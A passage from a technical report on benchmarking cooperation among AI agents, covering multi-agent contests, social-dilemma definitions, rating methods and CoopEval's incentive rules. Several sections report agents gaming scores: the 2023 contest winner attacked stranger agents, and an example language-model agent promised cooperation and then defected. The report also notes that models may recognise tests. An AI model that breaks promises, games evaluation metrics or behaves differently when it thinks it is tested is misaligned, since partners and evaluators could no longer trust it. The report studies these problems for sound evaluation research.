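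The lines can also cross. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives an example with six agents. The game is a stag hunt, like the earlier one with two hunters, so an agent earns more by defecting only when too few others cooperate. If three of the other five cooperate, it earns about 800 by cooperating and about 490 by defecting.

Many researchers still count a stag hunt as a social dilemma. The definition in Guo, Fang and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* (2026) requires that defecting pay better either when many others cooperate ("greed") or when few do ("fear"). This definition is looser than the one at the start of this report, under which each agent always gains by defecting. An agent could do well in a stag hunt by trusting its partners, without having to resist a chance to exploit them.

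To draw the diagram for a complex environment, researchers need some agents that cooperate and others that defect. *SocialJax* (2025) uses agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. These labels can be wrong, because an agent that shares in the rewards of others' work may learn to do nothing. This is partly why agents trained for the group's benefit did worse overall than selfish ones in the 2021 Melting Pot tests. The diagram also compares only two behaviors, and a third might avoid the dilemma.

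If the agents differ, each type needs its own pair of lines. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) includes a harvest game in which apples are worth more to some agents than to others. Both types earned less by cooperating, so the game was a dilemma for both.

More cooperation isn't always better, even in a genuine dilemma. Suppose three cleaners are enough to keep the river in the example clean, so a fourth and fifth add nothing. If all five agents clean, each gets 8 apples, for a total of 40. If only three clean, they still get 8 each and the other two get 13 each, for a total of 50. Guo and colleagues' definition still counts this as a dilemma, but Willis and colleagues' does not, because it requires every additional cooperator to increase total welfare. An evaluator who scored agents by how much they cleaned would reward unnecessary cleaning.

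### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

More than 600 people entered a contest based on Melting Pot in 2023. They had to submit agents for four substrates: a prisoner's dilemma for eight agents that move around a map, a berry-planting game for sixteen, Clean Up, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine agents claim walls and can attack each other. Teams could practice on 22 public scenarios, and the organizers kept 51 others for the final. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best of the organizers' baseline agents.

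The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate and used no machine learning. In Clean Up, its agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of moves. It treated any neighbor that didn't make the same moves as an outsider and attacked when it could.

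The contest was meant to reward cooperation with strangers, but the winning entry detected and attacked strangers in one of the four substrates. The scoring allowed this because it counted only the focal agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, especially if the team had written its rules by hand. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. The Southampton team in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament had also won by writing programs that could recognize their teammates.

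The held-out scenarios were also less new to the teams than they should have been. During a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. The organizers later concluded that the final scenarios had probably been too similar to the public ones. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and very badly on others, so the organizers suggested ranking teams on each substrate separately in future.

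### Scores without cooperation

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the skills behind these scores. The organizers had labeled each of the 51 scenarios with its cooperative demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that tended to go with lower scores. They then estimated each entry's ability to meet each demand, along with a "base chance", which describes how well the entry did when a demand was absent. All estimates lie between 0 and 1.

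The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and the base chance if it doesn't. The table compares one of the winning team's entries with one from Team 5, which ranked lower.

| Estimate | Winning team | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Being a visitor | 0.97 | 0.64 |
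| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Coping with time pressure | 0.39 | 0.54 |

In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of about 0.29 for the winning team and 0.22 for Team 5. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, the winning team's predicted score drops to 0.14, below Team 5's 0.19. More generally, Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, and that some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

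The link between base chance and overall score is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the demands are rare, so both numbers depend largely on the same results. A high base chance may also just mean that an agent is good at finding its way around and collecting rewards.

The estimates for individual abilities are uncertain too. The model ignores which substrate a scenario uses, so the winning team's low reciprocity estimate may partly reflect trouble with one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where Trivedi and colleagues found it especially weak. Time pressure appears in exactly the same scenarios as partner choice and ostracism, so nobody can tell which of the three caused the difficulty. A high estimate for being a visitor doesn't prove that an agent fits in, because an agent visiting a population of altruistic cleaners can do well by only picking apples. The harm to background agents is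 more direct evidence that the contest's score failed to measure cooperation.

### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organizers ran a successor for language-model agents in late 2024, and Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025. In Concordia, the world consists of text. Each agent describes what it wants to do, and another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens. The contest had five environments:

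| Environment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favorite pubs try to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages |
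| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support |

Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Entrants could change only the scaffolding, which is the code that manages an agent's memory, does calculations and builds the prompts for the model. The organizers also limited the number of calls to the model. A richer team therefore couldn't win by using a better model, and differences in score came from the agents' design.

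Teams spent two months testing their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then ran the 25 final entries on 14 unseen scenarios, which changed the time, place, number of players and partners. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one, but low in most. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios.

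Before the contest, the organizers labeled the environments with the skills they expected agents to need. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of five skills an environment required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best entries from the baseline. The worst entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, which means recognizing uncooperative acts and responding in a way that keeps others cooperating.

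It's hard to separate these skills with only five environments. All except Haggling, which involves bargaining over fruit, have the persuasion label. Persuasion could therefore appear difficult because of anything else that makes Haggling easier than the other four.

The five best entries and the baseline then played each other. MegaMind, an agent that chose between several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had come first against the organizers' characters. Against the other finalists it came last by Elo, a rating based on who beats whom, and fourth by three other methods. The new winner had previously been fourth by Elo. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with other agents without forgetting its own profit. The model and scaffolding had not changed, so the new partners probably explain much of the change in ranking.

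Agents sometimes lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another, failures that had more to do with Gemma 2's limitations than with cooperation. Smith and colleagues report results only for this model, which is now far less capable than the best models, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Newer models in mixed teams

Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In the new Clean Up, agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. The rules can be set in more than 57 million ways, so a model can't rely on a solution it remembers from training. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map. They can't send messages, but each can keep notes from one trial to the next.

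Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both environments. In the new Clean Up, its earnings jumped after the first trial and stayed high. But learning the rules didn't ensure cooperation. In teams of copies of one model, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In the new Commons Harvest, every team eventually ate the last apple. Even the strongest model described the dilemma in its notes and still failed to resolve it, so a lack of understanding can't fully explain the result.

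The researchers also put five different models in one team. A single cooperative agent kept the river clean for everyone and earned less as a result, but it could not save the orchard. This makes sense because one agent can clean for the whole team, but another agent can eat any apple it leaves on the tree.

The partners in these mixed teams are unfamiliar but aren't drawn from a fixed background population, so a model's score depends on which four other models are in its team. Guo and colleagues also used only three sets of hidden rules in each environment. The results show that cooperation is still difficult for current models, but are not enough to reliably rank how well each model would cooperate with strangers.

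### Who decides what counts as cooperative

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines an agent as cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while raising social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. The organizers of both contests had to decide whose welfare counts and how to add it up, because the definition doesn't specify either.

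In Concordia's labor dispute scenario, striking counts as cooperation because it can raise every worker's pay. The boss might see a strike as collusion, much as customers would see an agreement between sellers to raise prices. Whether a strike increases total welfare depends on how much the boss loses and whether the evaluator counts that loss.

For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues defined welfare as the sum of all the agents' rewards, but they say other measures are reasonable. If one outcome gives two agents 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each, the sum favors the first, while a measure based only on the worst-off agent's reward favors the second. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the background agents earn and how equally they share any gain or loss. Reporting these would have exposed the 2023 winner's tactics.

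The choice of partners can also decide which agent wins. Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma includes some bots that always cooperate and some "grim" bots that cooperate until an agent defects against them, then defect forever. In the ten-round dilemma from the start of this report, an agent that always defects scores 50 against a bot that always cooperates and 14 against a grim bot. An agent that always cooperates scores 30 against both. If half the bots always cooperate and half are grim, the defector averages 32 and wins. Switching one bot in ten from always cooperating to grim lowers the defector's average to 28.4, and the cooperator wins.

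No one knows the right proportion of each kind of partner, because it depends on whom the agent will meet after release. Concordia's designers based their characters on an intuitive sense of how people behave, including naive altruists, stubborn characters and people who cooperate only if others do. Real partners would also adapt to an agent that kept exploiting them, whereas a bot can respond only in the ways its designer has prepared. Reporting the score against each kind of partner separately makes the bias easier to see and lets a principal who expects mostly grim partners give those results more weight.

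## Turning outcomes into scores and rankings

An agent's rank depends on both what the evaluator counts and which partners the agent meets. Suppose three programs play ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against each other and against copies of themselves. One always cooperates, one always defects and one plays tit for tat. The table totals each program's results over its three matches, except in the fourth row, and shows the best result in bold.

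| Measure | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 60 | **74** | 69 |
| Points for both players | **170** | 93 | 143 |
| Gap between the players' points | 50 | 55 | **5** |
| Most a partner can get ahead in one match | 50 | **0** | 5 |
| Points for both players, minus harm to outsiders | 70 | **93** | 43 |

A principal choosing an agent will care most about its own points and about its exploitability, which here is the most that a partner can get ahead of it. Someone running a marketplace may care more about the total. The gap shows how evenly the players share their gains, although two agents that both earn nothing also have no gap. For the last row, suppose that the players are sellers, that cooperating means keeping prices high, and that every round in which both do so costs customers 5 points. The defector then comes first because it never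 helps to keep prices high. (The collusion index measures this kind of harm indirectly, through the sellers' profits.)

To combine these measures into a single number, the evaluator has to decide how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. It's safer to publish them separately.

### Elo and circular results

Evaluators often reduce head-to-head results to a single rating for each agent. The most common system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It predicts the probability that A beats B from their ratings:

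1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. With a typical setting, a 64% favorite gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings therefore depend only on each agent's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy wins half its games on average, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

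This also happens with real agents. One version of the Go program AlphaGo (A) beat another version (B) in 70% of games. B beat a rival program, Zen, in every game, but Zen beat A in 60% of games. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo. The ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings among A, B and Zen.

Chance can also produce such cycles, so it's hard to say how common they are. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a card-game tournament with 50 agents in which 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 were circular. But if every pairing were a coin toss, 25% of trios would be circular, so some of these cycles may come from close pairings in which the weaker agent got lucky. *Game Arena* (2026) tested this with 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. Samples of 1,000 games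 contained about two cycles on average, while the full data contained none.

Elo can also mislead when some agents are near-copies of each other. Suppose a second copy of scissors is added to rock-paper-scissors, each strategy plays each of the others once, and a tie counts as half a win. Rock beats both copies of scissors and loses to paper, so its average win rate is 2/3. Paper beats only rock, so its rate is 1/3. Each copy of scissors beats paper, loses to rock and ties with the other copy, so its rate is 1/2. All three strategies had a win rate of 1/2 before the copy was added, and none of them has improved. Elo would now rate rock about 180 points above paper and give it a 74% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses to paper. A developer could exploit this by entering many copies of an agent that its main entry beats.

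### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy in which adding copies of an agent doesn't change the scores. The evaluator converts each win rate p in the table into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so a 50% win rate becomes 0 and a 99% win rate becomes 4.6. A 100% win rate would become infinite, so the evaluator has to cap it. The evaluator then imagines a game in which two players each choose an agent from the list, or a random mix of agents, and receive its log-odds against the other player's choice. This game always has a Nash equilibrium. If it has several, the evaluator uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across the agents. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

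In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is one third of each strategy. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves rock and paper at one third each and splits the remaining third equally between the two copies of scissors. All four strategies score 0, as they should.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the method ranks the others by their results against it. This can make the ranking unstable, because a few extra games between two closely matched agents could change it. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins slightly more than half, it gets all the weight and B's score drops to −1.5, well below C's, even though B usually beats C.

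Evaluators can also compare agents across tasks with Nash averaging, in which one imaginary player chooses the agents and the other chooses the tasks on which they do worst. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to eight agents and 54 Atari games. All the weight went to four games, and the result was a four-way tie. After the researchers added results for a human and for a program that moved at random, the weight again went to four games, but only one was the same. Balduzzi and colleagues count it as an advantage of Nash averaging that adding easy tasks can't inflate anyone's score. They also acknowledge that it takes control away from the evaluator, who may have good reasons to care about the other 50 games.

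Nash averaging has a more basic problem in mixed-motive tests because it assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, so a method based on wins would rank it below the defector however many points it earned. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging to games with any number of players and any mix of motives. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and no player would do better by committing to a strategy of its own before the draw.

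### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank agents by how well they would spread through a population. The evaluator first estimates the payoffs for every combination of agents. The method then imagines a population for each role in the game, such as buyer and seller, in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent at random. The others tend to copy whichever agent earns more, until the newcomer has either taken over or died out. If the newcomer earns d more than the existing agent in a population of m members, it takes over with probability

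(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

The parameter α sets how strongly success affects copying. In a population of 50 with α = 0.1, a newcomer that earns 1 point more than the existing members takes over the population about 9.6% of the time, one that earns the same does so 2% of the time, and one that earns 1 point less almost never does. From these probabilities, the evaluator calculates the share of time the populations spend with each agent in the long run, and ranks the agents by that share. The ranking can depend on α, so Omidshafiei and colleagues advise starting with a small value and increasing it until the ranking stops changing.

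α-Rank works for mixed-motive games with several players and different roles, and it shows cycles as cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time with each strategy. It also avoids having to find a Nash equilibrium, which can be very hard in large games, or to choose among several. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight agents in a game with seven roles can combine in more than two million ways.

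α-Rank doesn't solve the problem of copies either. With a second copy of scissors and strong selection, a population of paper has two possible invaders instead of one. It therefore lasts half as long, and the shares become 40% for rock and 20% for each of the others. The method also measures survival, which can be very different from welfare. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a single defector can take over a population of cooperators, so defection gets nearly all the weight. That may be a fair prediction of what will spread when users copy whichever agent earns most. It's a poor reason to call defection the best strategy.

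### Ranking by voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. The evaluator then combines the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids having to convert scores in different units, such as apples in one environment and dollars in another, to a common scale.

The rule used to combine rankings can determine which agent wins. Suppose agents finish in the order A, B, C in three scenarios and B, C, A in two. A beats B in three of the five scenarios and also beats C in three, so A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the agent that beats each other agent in a majority of scenarios. The Borda rule gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the evaluator removes C, which never beats B, A wins under Borda too.

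The Copeland rule counts how many other agents each agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The table shows which of three useful properties each rule has.

| Rule | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by near-copies | If two sets of tasks have the same winner, so do all the tasks together |
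|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries, the method Lanctot and colleagues prefer, avoids this limitation by returning probabilities. For each pair of agents, the evaluator counts the tasks on which each agent does better and subtracts one count from the other. These margins become the payoffs of a game like the one in Nash averaging, and the result is the game's equilibrium mix of agents. To get a full ranking, the evaluator removes every agent in the mix and repeats the calculation with the rest. A change in one close pairing can still turn a clear winner into a three-way tie.

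Voting ignores the margin of each win. An agent that wins three scenarios by one point and loses two by a thousand would be a Condorcet winner. Voting also gives extra weight to near-identical tasks, because each one gets a vote. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let the evaluator set the weights, while Balduzzi and colleagues want a method that removes duplicate tasks automatically. If the duplicates reflect how often an agent will face that situation after release, keeping them makes sense.

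Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting predicts results better than Elo, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. For each of 50 random splits of the data, they ranked the players on most of the games and predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others. The Copeland voting rule made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but the Borda rule made more, so voting doesn't predict better in general. In Game Arena's Werewolf data, Elo and two voting rules produced the same ranking. The choice of method matters more when competitors are closely matched, as in the Concordia final, where Elo and other methods disagreed.

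### Solving an estimated game

An evaluator can use empirical game-theoretic analysis to study which agents people would choose if everyone could pick freely, instead of ranking the agents. The evaluator simulates every combination of a few strategies many times, enters the average payoffs in a table and looks for equilibria.

The table below does this for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each cell shows the points that the strategy on the left earns against the one at the top. The late defector plays tit for tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth.

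| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit for tat | Late defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| **Always defects** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 27 |
| **Late defector** | 32 | 9 | 32 | 28 |

Without the late defector, two pairs are equilibria: both agents always defect and earn 10 each, or both play tit for tat and earn 30 each. Once the late defector is added, the tit-for-tat pair is no longer an equilibrium, because either player can earn 32 by switching to the new strategy. A pair of late defectors is then an equilibrium until someone adds a strategy that defects from the ninth round. Analysts therefore repeat a cycle, described by Wellman and colleagues, in which they solve the table, use the result to decide which strategies to add, and simulate again.

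These programs never act at random, so one match gives the exact payoff. Most agents do act at random, so their payoff table contains sampling error. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true payoff, a pair of strategies that looks like an equilibrium could still leave a player up to 0.10 to gain by switching. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) uses statistical bounds to calculate how much data is needed to guarantee a given accuracy. Under the simplest, Hoeffding's bound, a game with three players, three strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1 needs about 1,620 runs of each of its 27 strategy combinations to keep every estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error would quadruple the number of runs.

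### Changing the balance of cooperation and competition

Pant and Yu tested whether rankings of learning algorithms hold when agents' rewards depend more on their partners' results. They trained 16 algorithms in each of Coopetition-Gym's 20 environments under three kinds of reward, keeping each environment's rules the same. With private rewards, each agent receives only its own payoff. With integrated rewards, it also receives a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. With cooperative rewards, every agent receives the group's average payoff.

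Some of the algorithms are independent, training each agent only on its own experience. Others use centralized training, in which agents learn with information about the whole group but later act alone. In an environment modeled on Apple's App Store, the best independent algorithm beat the best centralized one by 8.1% with private rewards, but trailed it by 1.7% with integrated rewards and 3.5% with cooperative rewards. Which type did better changed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. In a six-agent environment, three algorithms succeeded in 35 of their 39 runs with private rewards but failed in every run with integrated or cooperative rewards.

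A ranking under one kind of reward is therefore weak evidence about the ranking under another. Why the leaders change is less clear, because integrated rewards include partners' payoffs, which changes both how the agents are trained and how success is measured. Rescoring all the trained agents on the same measure, such as total payoff, would help separate the two effects.

### Scoring reasoning and messages

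*M3-BENCH* scores agents' reasoning and messages as well as their moves. It covers 24 games, from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf, and compares 11 language models with 50 people. Fixed rules score the moves, while a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the reasoning and labels the messages.

One example report describes an agent that cooperated for most of a ten-round dilemma. It promised in round 9 to "keep cooperating to the end", then defected in round 10. Its stated reasons had changed from building trust to maximizing its final payoff. Its cooperation rate alone would have made it look trustworthy.

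On the hardest games, GPT-5 pro scored 92 out of 100 for reasoning, 82 for actions and 67 for messages. People scored 78, 81 and 85. The researchers conclude that reasoning models think well but communicate poorly. However, the judge was one of the 11 models tested, and its scores may reflect a bias toward a certain style of message. The researchers report that their main conclusions held when they used other judges.

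They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its choice, so the reasoning score measures only the quality and consistency of what the model writes. A broken promise is good evidence even if the stated reasons are dishonest, because anyone can compare the message with the move. Kind reasons followed by kind actions are much weaker evidence, since an opportunist would produce the same record until defection benefited it. An evaluator can learn more by changing the situation, for example by revealing which round is last. If an agent says it cooperates out of goodwill but defects whenever it knows this, its behavior contradicts its explanation.

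### Simple games or properties of agents

Some researchers in cooperative AI argue that we would learn little from more prisoner's dilemma scores. The game is far simpler than the situations agents will face, and models have probably read about it in training. Their choices can change with how the game is described, even when the payoffs stay the same. A high cooperation rate can also be falsely reassuring, since a model may cooperate because it hasn't noticed that defecting has a higher payoff or because it has recognized a test.

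These researchers propose testing properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments at a cost to itself, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it is spiteful. One kind of study measures how strongly an agent has a property, and another measures how that property affects the outcome when agents meet. The approach also requires separating what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent able to deceive may rarely do so. The main risk is that the list of properties omits one that matters. Full simulations are still useful for checking whether the measured properties predict what groups of agents do.

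M3-BENCH defends simple games on the grounds that failures in them are easier to explain. In an open-ended simulated town, an agent might break a deal because it forgot the deal, misread its partner or wanted the money. A small game can rule out most of these explanations. Researchers have also studied people in the same games for decades, so agents' behavior can be compared with people's.

The two positions are compatible if the evaluator uses simple games to measure a property and doesn't treat the cooperation rate as the final result. To measure promise-keeping, for example, an evaluator could put the same payoffs into stories about loans, deliveries and fishing quotas, and vary the gain from breaking a promise from 1 point to 50. This would show how large the gain must be before the agent breaks a promise, and how much that threshold depends on the story. That seems more useful than another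 average from the standard game, though it still wouldn't show how the agent behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

### Runs, uncertainty and shared players

A win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points after 50 games, 7 points after 200 and 2 points after 2,400. The margin is smaller for lopsided results. Alpha-Kitten compared 20 trained agents against language models over 200 games per pairing, which gave a margin of about 4 points. The top four agents were statistically tied, but the best agent, at 92.8%, was clearly better than the worst, at 82.5%.

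The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one result. In the same study's tournament, 23 of the 50 agents moved at least two places when the ranking counted whole matches instead of single games, a difference that more data wouldn't resolve.

Training the same learning algorithm again can produce a very different agent, so playing more games with one trained copy isn't enough to evaluate the algorithm. When Pant and Yu added new training runs to their original seven, the average returns of four algorithms in one environment fell by 59 to 93%. For two of these algorithms, a statistical test supported dividing the runs into two groups, one with high returns and one with low. When runs split this way, the average describes almost none of the trained agents, so evaluators should show the individual runs.

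Games that share players aren't independent either. Suppose two agents each play 1,000 games with each of four partners. The first agent outscores the second by 10 and 8 points with two partners and trails by 6 and 4 points with the other two, so it leads by 2 points on average. If the evaluator treats the 8,000 games as independent, this lead may look statistically significant. But the evaluator has sampled only four partners, and the lead varies so much from partner to partner that its average has a standard error of about 4 points. A different set of partners could easily reverse the lead, and playing more games with the same four wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

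Game Arena's researchers checked their ranking by repeatedly drawing random samples of games. This shows how much the ranking depends on luck within the games, but not whether it would change with a different set of models. An evaluator can test that by removing one model at a time, along with all its games, and recalculating the ranking.

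## Comparing rules that make cooperation pay

People who run a platform can choose its rules, but usually not which agents join or what those agents' principals want. To compare rules fairly, an evaluator keeps the agents and the basic game the same and changes only what the agents can see, promise or hand over to others. Developers had to build earlier learning agents for one set of rules, but a language model can read a new set and start playing.

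*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting. None of them forbids defection or adds points from outside the game. The comparison leaves out simply letting the agents talk before they play, because defection remains the dominant move in a prisoner's dilemma whatever they say.

### How each rule works

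When the same agents play repeatedly, they can respond to each other's earlier moves. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Both agents plan to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect from then on. An agent that keeps to this plan can expect 15 points. One that defects from the start can expect 9, made up of 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four. Cooperating does at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half. The agents must not know which round is the last, because they would then have reason to defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

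Under a reputation rule, an agent meets a new partner each round but can see how that partner treated others. These records can be hard to interpret. Suppose agent A defected against agent B. If B had cheated earlier partners, A was delivering the punishment that makes cheating unprofitable, but if B had always cooperated, A was exploiting it. A's record looks the same in both cases, so A's next partner also needs B's record, and perhaps the records of the agents B had met.

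Mediation lets agents delegate their move to a third party whose plan is public. A suitable mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and acting independently earns at most 1. If the other agent acts independently, the mediator defects, which is the best reply to either move. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting independently.

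Under contracting, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2.5, the payoffs become:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 against a cooperator, where defecting would earn 2.5, and 2.5 against a defector, where defecting would earn 1, so it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect. Both agents should sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get 1 each.

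Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four rules. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each rule can make the better outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, even in situations the plan never leads to, so any threats must be worth carrying out. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires the full chain of past partners. In the proof, agents follow the cooperative plan and return to the original Nash equilibrium if anyone departs from it. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four rules, so the theorem can't be used to predict which outcome real agents will reach.

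### The CoopEval results

The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, the same model without it, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. There were four social dilemmas:

| Game | What happens | Each gets if all defect | Each gets if all cooperate |
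|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | As above, with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Public goods | Three agents each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is split equally | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two agents each pick a number from 2 to 5; if the numbers differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for the agent that picked it and minus 2 for the other | 2 | 5 |
| Trust | One agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

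For repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80% chance of another round. For mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a design, then voted for every design it approved of. A winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. One form of reputation showed only the partner's recent games, while the fuller form also showed the recent games of the partner's earlier partners.

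| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

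Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracting came first on average, but its lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game, and repetition did best in the trust game. The order of mediation and repetition is also uncertain, because the gap between them is 0.11 and the reported margin of error on repetition alone is 0.14.

Contracts probably did well because one good proposal was usually enough. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90% of the time, and agents signed the winning contract even more often. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best move but still chose at random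 to "stay unpredictable".

The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the fuller record did more harm than good, but the evidence for this is weak. When they varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did better in two of the five settings.

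Long records can themselves reduce cooperation, at least in some models. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated throughout. A different kind of reputation might also work better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has agents gossip about each other in ordinary language, and *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that this can sustain cooperation. CoopEval gave its agents raw histories and no shared standard for judging them, so its low scores are evidence against that design more than against reputation in general.

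### When successful models spread

These averages weight all six models equally, but users will tend to switch to whichever model earns more. CoopEval simulates this switching with replicator dynamics, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, the evaluator calculates what each model earns against the current mix, multiplies its share by e^(0.1 × earnings), and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

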